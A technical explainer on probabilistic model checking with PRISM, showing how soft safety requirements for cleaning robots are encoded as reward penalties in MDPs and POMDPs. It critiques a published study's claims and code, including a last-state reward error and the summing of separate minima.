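# Encoding soft safety requirements as penalties in probabilistic strategy synthesis

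## Planning under uncertainty and the cleaning-robot example

In probabilistic strategy synthesis, a program computes the rules a machine follows when the results of its actions are uncertain, instead of an engineer writing them by hand. The engineer writes a model of the machine and its surroundings, including the odds that an action goes wrong, and states what the machine should achieve. The program then searches for the rules that best achieve this goal in the model.

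The programs that do this are called probabilistic model checkers. PRISM is probably the most widely used, and Storm is a newer alternative. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to work in the 1980s on the correctness of randomised algorithms, and describes a more recent shift, especially in robotics, from verification towards generating controllers that meet a specification from the start.

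A model checker can check some safety requirements that it cannot impose as conditions when synthesising a strategy. One workaround is to assign a numerical penalty to every unsafe state and ask for the strategy with the lowest expected total penalty. Schnittka and Gleirscher (2024) did this for a team of cleaning robots in *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks*. Whether the resulting strategy is safe depends a good deal on how large the penalties are.

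### One robot, two routes

Suppose a robot has to get from its charging dock to a school library. The short route crosses the entrance hall and takes two minutes, but the floor there is sometimes wet. One time in ten, the robot skids and needs another five minutes to free itself. The long route goes round the courtyard, takes six minutes and never fails.

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states S with one initial state, a finite set of actions A, and a transition function P. For each state and each action available there, P gives the probability of every possible next state. The robot's whole world fits in four lines:

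| State | Action | Next state | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | short | library (probability 0.9) or skidded (0.1) | 2 |
| dock | long | library | 6 |
| skidded | recover | library | 5 |
| library | wait | library | 0 |

An MDP combines choice and chance, as many games do. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches MDPs using a children's board game in which the player gets to choose only when the die shows a basket.

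A *path* is a sequence of states and actions in the model in which every step has a probability above zero. The robot can reach the library along three paths: by the short route without skidding, by the short route with a skid, or round the courtyard.

A *strategy*, written σ and often called a policy, is a function that takes the path so far and returns the next action or a probability distribution over actions. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomizes. This robot has a choice only at the dock, so it has two deterministic strategies, short and long. Once a strategy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and the result is an ordinary Markov chain called the *induced model*.

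The last column of the table is a *reward structure*, a set of non-negative numbers attached to actions or states and added up along a path. Here the numbers are minutes, so the aim is to keep the total low, despite the name "reward". The three paths take 2, 7 and 6 minutes. The short strategy therefore has an expected time of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 minutes, against 6 for the long one.

All of this assumes that the robot can observe the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption by adding a set of observations and a function that maps each state to the observation it produces. A strategy must then make the same choice after any two histories with the same actions and observations. Suppose the hall is either wet or dry all day, wet one day in ten, and the robot skids there exactly when it is wet. If the robot can observe the floor, it can take the short route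 on dry days and the long one on wet days, averaging 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 minutes without ever skidding. If it can't observe the floor, it must make the same choice on both kinds of day. The short route again averages 2.5 minutes with a one-in-ten chance of a skid, and the long route takes 6 minutes with no skids.

Hidden states also make memory valuable. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a small grid where two squares look identical. A strategy that reacts only to its current observation has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard, but one that keeps track of its moves and goes east twice before turning south has some chance.

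### Questions for a model checker

Engineers state requirements on paths in temporal logic. Three operators do most of the work (the exclamation mark means "not"):

- **F, "eventually".** `F library` holds on a path if the robot reaches the library at some point, however late.
- **G, "always".** `G !skidded` holds if the robot never skids anywhere along the path.
- **U, "until".** `!skidded U library` holds if the robot reaches the library and has not skidded before it gets there.

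Each operator has a version with a deadline, so `F<=10 library` requires the robot to reach the library within ten steps. "Until" requires the second event to happen, so a robot that sits safely in its dock forever fails `!skidded U library`. Schnittka and Gleirscher's explanation in words also counts "until" as true when the second event never happens, but that describes a separate operator, which PRISM's manual calls "weak until". Their own definition of F in terms of U works only if U requires the second event.

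A formula of this kind is true or false of a single path. A *P query* computes the probability that it is true. For example, `Pmax=? [ !skidded U library ]` gives the highest probability, over all strategies, that the robot reaches the library without skidding. The answer is 1, achieved by the long route. An *R query* computes an expected total from a reward structure. Applied to the minutes in the table, `Rmin=? [ F library ]` gives the lowest expected time for the robot to reach the library (a strategy under which it might never arrive has an infinite expected total). The answer is 2.5 minutes, achieved by the short route. These two reasonable queries produce opposite strategies for the same model because the first does not account for time and the second counts a skid only as five wasted minutes.

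The same thing happens in PRISM's *Robot navigation*, a tutorial exercise on a grid of six squares, one of them marked as a hazard. If the query is only for the maximum probability of reaching a certain goal square, the optimal strategy heads east, always enters the hazard, and reaches the goal with probability 0.5. If the query also requires the robot to avoid the hazard on the way, the best strategy immediately goes south and succeeds with probability 0.4. The robot avoids the hazard only when the query requires it, because doing so lowers the probability of reaching the goal by 0.1.

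A model checker can use a formula for *verification* or *synthesis*. In verification, the engineer checks whether a requirement holds, which for an MDP normally means under every strategy. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that a bound such as `P>=0.95 [ G !skidded ]` is true only if all strategies meet it. The library robot fails this check because the short route avoids a skid only nine times in ten. In synthesis, the engineer looks for a strategy that meets the requirement or gives the best value, which here is the long route. An engineer can also synthesise a strategy with one query, build its induced model, and then verify other requirements on that model to check whether this particular strategy meets them.

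Fewer types of query are available for POMDPs. PRISM's *Partially Observable Models* lists P queries with F or U and R queries with F, and the strategy must be able to observe the target. The list doesn't include G, but an engineer can often get an equivalent result by asking for the lowest probability that the bad event ever happens.

### The cleaning robots

Schnittka and Gleirscher, at the University of Bremen, set their problem in a public building such as a school. Hygiene in such buildings became a subject of public debate during the coronavirus pandemic, and German school guidelines and the standard DIN 77400 recommend how often floors need cleaning. Commercial cleaning robots often need someone to program their tasks by hand, or cannot adapt while running, but room use can change from day to day. They wanted a program that could generate a new schedule whenever conditions changed,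 along with proof that the schedule met the hygiene requirements.

Their model reduces the building to a graph of rooms and charging stations, with an edge wherever a robot can pass between them. Each robot has its own station, where it rests. At each time step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring place, and two robots may never be in the same place. A robot gains charge at a station and loses it anywhere else. A room without a robot gets dirtier at its own rate, and a visit resets its dirt to zero. This simplification makes the robots' task easier, and the authors mention a gradual cleaning rate as a possible refinement. In their main experiment the dirt rises by one unit an hour. Most rooms have a limit of 12, so a robot must visit them at least twice a day, and one room has a limit of 24.

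The schedule has a fixed length T and then starts again. In plain words, the requirements are these:

- At time T, every robot is back where it started.
- At time T, every battery holds at least a set minimum charge.
- No battery is ever empty.
- The dirt in a room never goes above that room's limit.
- No robot is in a room during the hours when people are using it.

The first two are needed so that the robots can repeat the schedule. The tool plans only T steps ahead, but the robots have to work day after day. If every cycle ends in a condition from which the same schedule can safely start again, the robots can keep repeating one good cycle. Strictly, the rooms must also be clean enough at T, and Schnittka and Gleirscher add that condition when they verify the finished strategy. Their dirt counter stops at the limit, so the formal check counts reaching the limit as a violation, which is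 slightly stricter than the wording above.

Oddly, the strategy also has no access to the rooms' dirt levels. The model that PRISM uses for synthesis instead gives each room an on/off flag, where "on" means that the room has reached its dirt limit. At each step without a robot in the room, the flag turns on with a fixed probability, which is 0.05 in one example and lower for rooms with a higher limit. A robot's visit turns it off. This crude approximation keeps the model small. Five rooms with counters from 0 to 12 have 13⁵ = 371,293 combinations of dirt levels, whereas five flags have only 32 combinations.

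If the strategy could see the flags, it could wait for one to come on and then send a robot. This would work for spills, but it would not keep dirt below a limit, because the room has already reached the limit when its flag comes on. A strategy that cannot see the flags has to rely on the probability that each one is on, which rises with every step since a robot last visited the room. This rising probability restores the gradual build-up of dirt that the flag had removed from the model. If a flag comes on with probability 0.05 per step, the probability that it is on is about 26% after six steps without a visit and about 46% after twelve.

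The strategy's inputs are the time, the robots' positions and their battery levels. None of these is random in the model, so the strategy amounts to a timetable of where each robot goes at each step. Schnittka and Gleirscher treat the hidden dirt as a source of robustness because the plan cannot rely on information about the floors, but this also prevents the plan from adapting when the floors are unusually dirty.

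Several of these difficulties had already come up in earlier PRISM work on search drones. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a small drone that searches a grid for objects, carries them to a depot and returns to base to recharge. Their original controller sent the drone home when its battery fell below a threshold. When they let PRISM choose when to recharge, they found it was better to do so whenever the drone was close to base. In one layout, the expected mission time fell from 285.8 to 138.0 and the probability of success rose from 0.949 to 0.975. In *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues later fed such strategies back into the controller of a simulated drone.

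The drone model also had to hide the objects' positions, since otherwise the best search is to fly straight to them. Giaquinta and colleagues tried POMDPs, found that PRISM's prototype did not scale, and went back to an MDP in which the chance of finding an object in an unexplored cell is the number of objects left divided by the number of unexplored cells. This was workable for a search, which ends once the drone has found everything, but cleaning never ends, so the cleaning-robot model uses a cycle of length T with conditions on how the cycle finishes.

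The two studies treat the battery differently. Giaquinta and colleagues added conditions to the drone model that exclude any move that would leave the drone without enough charge to get home. They did this to keep the model small, but it also means that no strategy can include such a move. Schnittka and Gleirscher's model allows moves that drain a battery to zero but penalizes them.

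## Why some temporal-logic constraints cannot be used as synthesis queries

Schnittka and Gleirscher write that temporal-logic constraints are fine for verification, but that synthesis only works if every path can eventually fulfil all of them. For example, a query might require that a robot's battery is never empty. If any path in the model leads to an empty battery, they say, PRISM cannot find a reward-optimal strategy under that constraint. They call this a known limitation of the formalism and use penalties instead.

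This description of PRISM's limits is too broad. Taken literally, it would exclude queries that PRISM can answer. The actual obstacles vary by requirement. There is a way around all of them for the battery requirement, but not for the dirt requirement.

### When a robot might never arrive

Suppose a robot has only two routes to its goal: a safe route that costs 5, and a shortcut that costs 2 but permanently strands the robot one time in ten. The engineer runs `Rmin=? [ F goal ]`, the query for the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. The robot accumulates less cost on the shortcut, 2 whether or not it gets stuck, but PRISM returns 5 and the safe route.

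This follows from a rule in PRISM's *Reward-based properties* that the expected reward is infinite if the probability of reaching the target is below 1. Norman, Parker and Zou apply the same rule to single paths in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, the paper behind PRISM's treatment of POMDPs. A path that reaches the target has the reward the robot accumulates before getting there, and a path that never reaches it has a reward of ∞. The shortcut's expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞.

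PRISM's developers chose this rule and could have chosen another. Their reason, given in PRISM's FAQ, is that a path that never reaches its goal will usually accumulate costs forever. This is clearly right for time but less natural for energy, since a robot with a dead battery uses none. The rule applies in both cases. In *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*, a thread on the PRISM forum, Susu (2010) noticed that an unreachable target gave an infinite answer even when every reward in the model was 0. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that this was the definition.

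PRISM also offers a query with no target, `Rmin=? [ C ]`, which adds up the costs along the whole path. The current version, PRISM 4.11 (released 9 October 2026), added full support for it. If the robot incurs no more costs after it arrives or gets stuck, this query returns a cost of 2 and selects the shortcut. With a target, then, the robot takes the safe route only because failure has infinite cost, which no saving can outweigh. It would still take the safe route if that route cost 5,000 and the shortcut failed once in a million trips.

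The rule stops being useful when every route can fail. Suppose the safe route now strands the robot 1% of the time and the shortcut 50% of the time:

| Route | Cost | Chance of stranding | Expected cost in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 5 | 1% | ∞ |
| shortcut | 2 | 50% | ∞ |

Both strategies have an infinite score, so PRISM returns infinity and the query doesn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 50% risk. The P query `Pmax=? [ F goal ]` does, and gives 0.99 and the safe route. But a P query ignores costs, so it would choose a route that cost 5,000 over the safe route if it failed 0.9% of the time instead of 1%.

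### One safe strategy is enough

Schnittka and Gleirscher also state their claim formally. They say PRISM cannot use a minimum-reward query for a formula if the minimum probability of satisfying it is below 1, meaning that some strategy might violate it.

The first version of the example contradicts this. A robot that takes the shortcut reaches the goal with probability 0.9, so the minimum probability is 0.9, but PRISM still finds the lowest-cost safe strategy.

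The correct condition is in PRISM's FAQ, and it comes in two halves:

- The *minimum* expected reward is finite exactly when the *maximum* probability of reaching the target is 1.
- The *maximum* expected reward is finite exactly when the *minimum* probability of reaching the target is 1.

The minimum expected reward is finite if at least one strategy is certain to reach the target. Strategies that might fail have infinite expected reward, so they don't affect the minimum, but a single one makes the maximum infinite. Schnittka and Gleirscher's condition is the right one for maximum rewards, but they are minimising, so they may have mixed up the two cases.

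Some paths in the cleaning model end with an empty battery, but this doesn't matter as long as at least one timetable always keeps some charge. The paper's own experiments produced such timetables.

The dirt requirement is different because, in the model that PRISM uses for synthesis, a room's flag can come on at any step when no robot is there. With five rooms, one robot and a schedule of 24 steps, at least four rooms have no robot in them at every step. If each of those rooms' flags has a 0.05 probability of coming on per step, the probability that no flag comes on during the whole schedule is at most 0.95⁹⁶, or about 0.7%, under any strategy. If the engineer required every flag to stay off, all strategies would have an infinite expected cost, like the two risky routes in the table.

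The claim is right that this query fails, but wrong about why. The query fails because every strategy might violate the requirement, whereas Schnittka and Gleirscher's condition needs only one that might. The failure also depends on the simplified flags. In the more detailed model that they use for verification, dirt rises by a fixed amount each hour, and a good timetable is certain to keep every room below its limit. A constraint on the dirt would work in that model, but its size is the reason for using flags.

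### Giving "never" an end date

The battery requirement raises a separate problem because it is about something that must *never* happen. An R query adds up costs until its formula first becomes true. For `F library`, that is when the robot reaches the library. For `G c>0`, where c is the battery's charge, there is no such moment, because a finite part of a path can only prove an "always" formula false. However long the battery has lasted, it might still run out at the next step.

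For this reason PRISM restricts R queries with a temporal formula to *co-safe* formulas. A path that satisfies a co-safe formula does so within a finite time, and nothing that happens later can change that. In practice PRISM checks which operators the formula contains, allowing F, U and X ("in the next step") but not G. This rule excludes even `G<=24 c>0`, "the battery is not empty during the next 24 steps", although 24 steps are always enough to determine whether a path satisfies it.

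The solution is to rewrite "never" as "not before a certain time". The cleaning schedule lasts T steps and the model has a clock t, so the engineer can write:

```
Rmin=? [ c>0 U t=T ]
```

This query gives the lowest expected cost up to time T among strategies that are certain to keep the battery from running out before then. A path on which the battery runs out early never satisfies the formula, so any strategy that could produce such a path has an infinite expected cost. PRISM's documentation gives an example of the same form for MDPs, `Rmin=? [ loc!=4 U loc=1 ]`, which minimises the expected cost of reaching location 1 without passing through location 4.

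There is a small gap in this rewrite. "Until" only requires charge *before* time T, so the battery could reach zero exactly at T. The requirements on how the cycle ends close that gap, and they can go into the same formula. Suppose the robot starts at station 0, must finish there with at least 3 units of charge, and has to stay out of room 2 between 8 and 10 o'clock. If x is its position, the query becomes:

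```
Rmin=? [ (c>0 & !(x=2 & t>=8 & t<10)) U (t=T & x=0 & c>=3) ]
```

This line covers every requirement for the cleaning robots except the limit on dirt. It works as long as the model is an MDP.

### What PRISM accepts for POMDPs

The cleaning model is a POMDP, because Schnittka and Gleirscher hide the dirt flags from the strategy. PRISM accepts far fewer queries for POMDPs. According to the PRISM manual for version 4.11, the main differences are these:

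| | MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in P queries | F, U, G and combinations of them | F, U or G, one at a time |
| Formulas in R queries | F and other co-safe formulas | F only |
| Deadlines such as `F<=10` | yes | no |
| Hidden variables in the target | not applicable | no |

The G in the last column was not in the older PRISM list. The entry for R queries has not changed, so the "until" query from the last section is not available for POMDPs. Multi-objective queries, which can combine a cost with a bound on a probability, are not available for them either.

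A P query can still produce a safe strategy. In version 4.11 the engineer can write `Pmax=? [ G c>0 ]` for a POMDP, provided that the strategy can observe the charge. But this is a poor way to plan a cleaning schedule, because a robot that sits on its charger all day achieves the maximum probability of 1. Adding the conditions for the end of the cycle doesn't help, since the idle robot is in the right place at time T with a full battery. Even among timetables that do clean and are certain to be safe, the query doesn't select for the lowest energy use.

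### One safe strategy is enough for POMDPs too

Under Norman and colleagues' definitions, the condition on minimum rewards also holds for the cleaning model, which is a POMDP, but it needs one refinement. They define the minimum expected cost as the greatest lower bound over all strategies that the POMDP allows, so one strategy that is certain to reach the target is enough to make the minimum finite. They define the maximum probability as a least upper bound, which can be 1 in a POMDP even if no strategy attains it, because a series of strategies can get closer and closer to 1. Every strategy in such a series still has an infinite expected cost. The exact condition for a finite minimum is therefore that some strategy reaches the target with probability 1.

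Their description of the algorithm is less clear. Before computing any costs, the algorithm removes the states with an infinite expected reward, which they describe as "the states that do not reach the target with probability 1". This could mean the states from which every strategy might fail to reach the target, or those from which at least one strategy might. If it meant the second, Schnittka and Gleirscher would be right about POMDPs.

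An example in the same paper rules that reading out. A robot starts at a random place in a maze of 11 locations and can detect only the walls immediately around it. If it drives into a wall, it stays where it is. A robot that always heads north therefore ends up against the top wall and never finds the target at the bottom unless it starts there, so at least one strategy fails from every other location. Yet the tool found the minimum expected number of moves, 4.3, and a strategy that achieves it.

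A larger version of the maze shows a real problem with POMDPs. A strategy that can't observe the state has to use a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the model could be in. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so PRISM computes values only for a grid of beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M, where M is the *grid resolution*, and estimates the values in between. It then builds a strategy from these values and calculates that strategy's actual value. The result is a range, with a lower bound from the grid and an upper bound from the strategy.

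For the larger maze, Norman and colleagues report these ranges:

| Resolution M | Points in the grid | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | ∞ |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

At resolution 2, the tool's strategy did not always reach the target, so its expected cost was infinite. At resolution 3, the tool found an optimal strategy, but it could not confirm this until resolution 6. An infinite upper bound for a POMDP therefore doesn't prove that every strategy can fail, because the grid may be too coarse. A finer grid often helps, but Norman and colleagues warn that raising the resolution by one step can make the bounds worse.

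Schnittka and Gleirscher ran their parameter tests at resolutions 1 to 4, while the default in the current version of PRISM is 10. They might have seen infinite results of this kind and concluded that the constraints themselves were unusable. This is only a guess, because they don't describe which queries they tried or what PRISM returned.

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies this combination of a firm requirement and a cost, seeking the lowest expected cost among strategies that reach the target with probability 1. The paper proves that if the costs can be any integers, no algorithm can even approximate the optimum in general. If all costs are positive, the optimal cost has an upper bound, but the bound is double exponential. These results concern runs of unlimited length. A cleaning schedule ends after T steps, so there are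 finitely many timetables to compare, and the difficulty is the size of the problem.

### Moving the constraint into the model

PRISM does not support "until" in R queries for POMDPs, but the engineer can encode the "until" constraint in the model instead. The model only has to record any violation and keep that record until the run ends. The query can then use F with a target that requires no recorded violation.

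For the battery, Schnittka and Gleirscher's model already does this. When a battery is empty, the robots can't make any further moves. Positions and charge levels stay as they are, and only the clock goes on counting to T. A battery that has run out at any time during the cycle is therefore still at zero at the end. For one robot, with the same station and minimum charge as before, the query would be:

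```
Rmin=? [ F (t=T & x=0 & c>=3) ]
```

A robot can never reach this target if it runs out of power, finishes in the wrong place or finishes with too little charge, so any strategy that allows one of these outcomes has an infinite expected cost. The strategy can observe the time, the position and the charge, so the target does not violate PRISM's rule about hidden variables.

A ban on being in a room while people are using it takes a little more work to encode, because the robot's final position doesn't show where it was earlier. A robot that was in room 2 at nine o'clock may be back at its station by the end of the day. The engineer can add a yes/no variable that starts as "yes" and permanently switches to "no" if the robot is in a room at a forbidden time, and then require the variable to be "yes" in the target. PRISM's FAQ recommends a small extra module of this kind to record whether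 a certain action has occurred. The strategy must be able to observe the new variable, but this adds no information, since the strategy already has access to the robot's past locations and times.

It seems, then, that Schnittka and Gleirscher could have made all their requirements except the one on dirt into real constraints, even in their POMDP. They don't discuss this possibility. Its drawback is that if no timetable met all of these requirements at once, every timetable would have an infinite cost, and the query would not help find the least bad one.

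### Why the dirt is different

None of these rewrites works for the dirt constraint. PRISM requires the target to be observable, which means that states with the same observation must be either all in the target or all outside it. For example, two states at time T can have the same positions and charge levels, with room 1 clean in one and dirty in the other. Both give the strategy the same observation, so PRISM doesn't allow the target "time T, and room 1 is clean", which includes only the first. P queries don't avoid the problem, because the formula after G must also be observable.

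Making the flags observable, or adding an observable variable that records whether any flag has ever come on, would let the strategy react to the dirt. Schnittka and Gleirscher hid the flags to prevent that. Every strategy would also still have an infinite cost, because with random flags each one is likely to violate the requirement at some point.

Rewards, unlike targets, may depend on hidden variables. Norman and colleagues define the reward of a belief as the average of the rewards of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

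R(b) = Σ b(s) · R(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s under the belief b. In the earlier example, a flag comes on with probability 0.05 per step. If each step in which the room is dirty adds a penalty of 10,000, the expected penalty per step is about 2,600 after six steps without a visit and about 4,600 after twelve. The growing penalty favors sending a robot, even though the strategy never observes the flag.

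## How requirements are written as penalties

Because penalties can depend on hidden variables, Schnittka and Gleirscher could put the limit on dirt into a reward structure. They moved all the other requirements there too. The query then needs only a target that every path reaches, and they chose the end of the schedule, `F t=T`.

Every path reaches the target because the model's clock advances at each step, whatever the robots do. Every strategy therefore has a finite expected cost, so the query always returns one, even if every possible timetable breaks some requirement. The returned strategy avoids unsafe states only if the penalties for them are large enough.

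After a battery runs out, an action called `fin` keeps the clock running without moving the robots. If the clock stopped, the battery requirement would become a hard constraint again while the others stayed soft.

### The list of costs

As PRISM's *Costs and rewards* explains, a reward structure is a list of items, each with a condition, called a *guard*, and a number. In each state, PRISM adds up the numbers of all the items whose guards are true. An item that starts with an action's name in square brackets applies to that action, and PRISM checks its guard in the state the robot is leaving.

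Suppose that a robot has its station at position 0, that its battery holds 4 units, and that it must finish with at least 3. With shorter names, Schnittka and Gleirscher's costs look like this:

```
rewards "penalties"
  c=0 : 10000000;                    // battery empty
  t=T & (x!=0 | c<3) : 10000000;     // wrong place or charge at the end
  d1=true : 10000;                   // room 1 flagged as dirty
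  d2=true : 10000;                   // room 2 flagged as dirty
endrewards

rewards "energy"
  t<T : 4-c;                         // units missing from a full battery
endrewards

rewards "room_use"
  x=2 & t>=8 & t<10 : 10000000;      // room 2 occupied from 8 to 10
endrewards
```

The item for the end of the cycle contains an "or", so a robot that finishes in the wrong place with too little charge receives the 10,000,000 penalty only once. If its battery is also empty, the first guard is true too, so the total penalty is 20,000,000.

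Only the dirt items involve chance. In the model as printed, at most one room's flag can come on at each step, so the rooms' probabilities must add up to at most 1. This limit doesn't change the expected penalty of a given timetable, since each room's share depends only on how often its own flag is on. Schnittka and Gleirscher found it ineffective to penalize a flag as heavily as an empty battery, because a flag shows only that a room might be too dirty.

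The flags also change when penalties begin. With a dirt counter, a room with a limit of 12 would incur no penalty for eleven hours and then the full penalty. With a flag that comes on with probability 0.05, the expected penalty is already 500 after the first hour without a robot. Even a timetable that keeps every room well below its limit therefore has a total expected penalty above zero.

The "energy" structure adds up how far the battery is below full at every step, rather than how much energy the robot uses. A unit of charge therefore counts again at each step until the robot replaces it. Suppose a robot loses one unit per step in a room and regains one per step at its station. Starting from a full battery, a one-step trip has a penalty of 1. A three-step trip uses three times as much energy but has a penalty of 9, which is 1 + 2 + 3 as the battery drains and 2 + 1 as it recharges. This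 favors short trips and early recharging, which may be good for a robot even if it doesn't save electricity.

### Two short schedules

This example uses the smallest possible school, with one station and one room next to it, and a schedule of four steps. The robot starts with a full battery of 4 units. Nobody is using the room, and its flag comes on with probability 0.05 at each step when no robot is there.

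In the good schedule, the robot goes to the room, returns, goes again and returns again. In the bad one, it goes to the room and stays there. These are the expected costs in each state:

| Time | Good schedule | Cost | Bad schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | station, charge 4 | 0 | station, charge 4 | 0 |
| 1 | room, charge 3 | 1 | room, charge 3 | 1 |
| 2 | station, charge 4 | 500 | room, charge 2 | 2 |
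| 3 | room, charge 3 | 1 | room, charge 1 | 3 |
| 4 | station, charge 4 | 500 | room, charge 0 | 20,000,000 |
| Total | | 1,002 | | 20,000,006 |

The penalties seem to have worked. The good schedule incurs an expected penalty of 500 each time the robot has been away from the room for one step. The bad schedule keeps the room perfectly clean but leaves the robot there with an empty battery.

### The last state is free

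PRISM computes different totals. According to its manual, the query `F t=T` adds up costs until the path reaches a state with t = T, but excludes the cost of that state. The last row of the table is therefore left out, and the total becomes 502 for the good schedule and 6 for the bad one.

The bad schedule is optimal under this query. Being away from the room at time 1, 2 or 3 would add at least 500, so any optimal strategy keeps the robot there at all three times. By then it has only 1 unit of charge left. Even if it goes home on the last step, it finishes with 2 units, so every optimal strategy breaks the requirement to finish with at least 3, which carries a penalty of 10,000,000.

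The same problem affects the reward structure printed in the study. The guard for the final position and charge is true only when t = T, and PRISM has stopped adding up rewards by then, so this penalty has no effect whatever its size. A battery that runs out exactly at time T also incurs no penalty. Penalties for earlier events still work. The problem also applies to POMDPs, because PRISM uses the same property language for them as for MDPs.

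It isn't clear whether this error affected the experiments. Neither the paper nor the entry for Schnittka and Gleirscher in PRISM's bibliography links to any model files, and the files they ran may differ from the printed code. Their published timetable for two robots brings both home at hour 24, but this could also happen with the printed code, because all moves in the last step carry the same penalty and PRISM might pick the one that leads home. Schnittka and Gleirscher check the final position and charge after synthesis, so they would have noticed errors in either.

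The easiest repair is to let the clock run for one more step:

```
t : [0..T+1] init 0;
[fin] error_or_final -> (t'=min(t+1,T+1));

Rmin=? [ F t=T+1 ]
```

The first two lines go into the model's time module, and the third is the new query. The robots still make T moves, because `fin` is the only action available at time T. The state at time T now comes before the target, so PRISM counts its cost exactly once. The totals go back to 1,002 and 20,000,006.

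An engineer could instead put the penalty on the last move, since PRISM counts penalties on the action that leads into the target. For example, `[at1] t=T-1 : 10000000` penalizes finishing in room 1. This takes more work because PRISM checks the guard before the move, so an item about the final charge must calculate the charge after the move. Each action also needs its own item, and with several robots every combination of moves is a separate action.

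A third option for an ordinary MDP is the query `C<=T+1`, which adds up the costs of the first T + 1 states and the moves out of them. The sum includes the cost of the state at time T if the model has a `fin` step there. PRISM doesn't offer this query for POMDPs.

### Adding up the costs before minimising

Schnittka and Gleirscher write their objective as a sum of three minimum-reward queries, one each for penalties, energy and room use. Taken literally, this sum is the wrong quantity, because each minimum can come from a different strategy and the robots can follow only one.

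The four-step school shows the difference. Compare the good schedule with an idle one, in which the robot stays at its station throughout. With the clock repaired, the expected costs are:

| Schedule | Penalties | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |
| idle | 4,756 | 0 | 4,756 |
| lowest value | 1,000 | 0 | 1,002 |

The two separate minima add up to 1,000, which neither schedule achieves. The lowest sum is 1,002. In general, for two costs A and B,

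min A(σ) + min B(σ) ≤ min [A(σ) + B(σ)]

where each minimum is over all strategies σ. The two sides are equal only if a single strategy is best for both costs.

The left-hand side doesn't identify a strategy, even though the gap of 2 looks harmless here. PRISM's *Strategies* explains that the tool generates an optimal strategy for the property it is checking. Three separate queries can therefore produce three different strategies, and the one for energy would leave the robot on its charger all day.

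Combining separately computed results is fine when there are no choices left to make. In *Negative reward* (2017), a thread on the PRISM forum, a user, Mark, wanted to model heating and cooling with a mixture of positive and negative rewards, which PRISM didn't support. Dave Parker suggested putting the two kinds into separate reward structures, making both positive, and subtracting one result from the other. Mark's model was a Markov chain, so both results described the same behaviour. Parker said he didn't know a good general algorithm for MDPs.

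PRISM still requires non-negative numbers for queries that add up rewards, so an engineer can't give a robot a bonus for good behaviour. This matters little when the schedule has a fixed length, because a penalty of 5 for every step spent away from a station ranks the timetables in the same order as a bonus of 5 for every step spent there.

Since Schnittka and Gleirscher report a single strategy for each run, they probably combined the costs, and the formula may just be shorthand. But anyone reproducing their work from the paper could easily make a mistake, because each R query uses only one reward structure, and PRISM uses the first in the file if the query doesn't name one. In the code above, the first is "penalties", so the query would leave out energy and occupied rooms.

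The solution is to put all the items into one structure and let PRISM add them up in each state:

```
rewards "total"
  c=0 : 10000000;
  t=T & (x!=0 | c<3) : 10000000;
  x=2 & t>=8 & t<10 : 10000000;
  d1=true : 10000;
  d2=true : 10000;
  t<T : 4-c;
endrewards

R{"total"}min=? [ F t=T+1 ]
```

Each missing unit of charge now adds a penalty of 1 per step, and every other number in the list is a penalty on the same scale. The next section explains how large these penalties must be.

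### Paying once or at every step

PRISM adds a state's cost at every step the robot spends in it. This makes sense for room use, because two hours in an occupied classroom are worse than one. It also makes sense for dirt, because the cost keeps growing until a robot comes to clean.

The penalty for an empty battery is 10,000,000 for each state in which it is empty, so the total depends on when the battery runs out. Suppose the schedule has 24 steps and the clock runs to 25. A battery that runs out at step 5 stays empty for 20 states, from step 5 to step 24, which adds 200,000,000. A battery that runs out at step 24 adds 10,000,000. In both cases the robot also finishes with too little charge, which adds another 10,000,000.

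An engineer may want earlier failures to carry larger penalties, since the robot misses more of its work. But this can reverse the ranking of strategies when failure is uncertain. For example, a strategy with a 10% chance of an empty battery from step 5 onwards, and no penalties otherwise, has an expected penalty of 10% of 210,000,000, or 21,000,000. A strategy that is certain to empty the battery at step 24 has an expected penalty of 20,000,000, so PRISM selects that one. This reversal doesn't occur for the cleaning robots because their batteries behave predictably, but it could happen in a model where a charger sometimes fails.

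How often the penalty applies determines what the engineer minimises. Applying a penalty of size K at every unsafe step gives an expected penalty of K times the expected number of unsafe steps. Applying it only once gives K · V(σ), where V(σ) is the probability that strategy σ ever breaks the requirement.

There are two easy ways to apply the battery penalty only once. One is to attach it to the move that empties the battery. If a move to room 1 uses one unit, the item is `[at1] c=1 : 10000000`, with a similar item for every other room. An empty battery can't recharge in this model, so the robot can make such a move only once. The other way is to delete the line for `c=0`. A battery that has run out is still empty at time T, so the item for the end of the cycle applies the penalty once, no matter when the battery ran out.

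Other violations are not permanently recorded in the state, so the model needs some memory of them. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) use a general method for this in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*. To compare the probabilities of reaching different sets of states, for example to check whether one outcome can be more likely than another, they extend each state with a list of the sets that the path has already visited. They then give a reward of 1 for entering a set that is not yet on the list, so the expected total reward for each set equals the probability of ever reaching it. When several of these probabilities concern the same strategy and starting state, they multiply each reward by its weight and combine the results in a single reward structure. The cleaning robots' costs should be combined in the same way.

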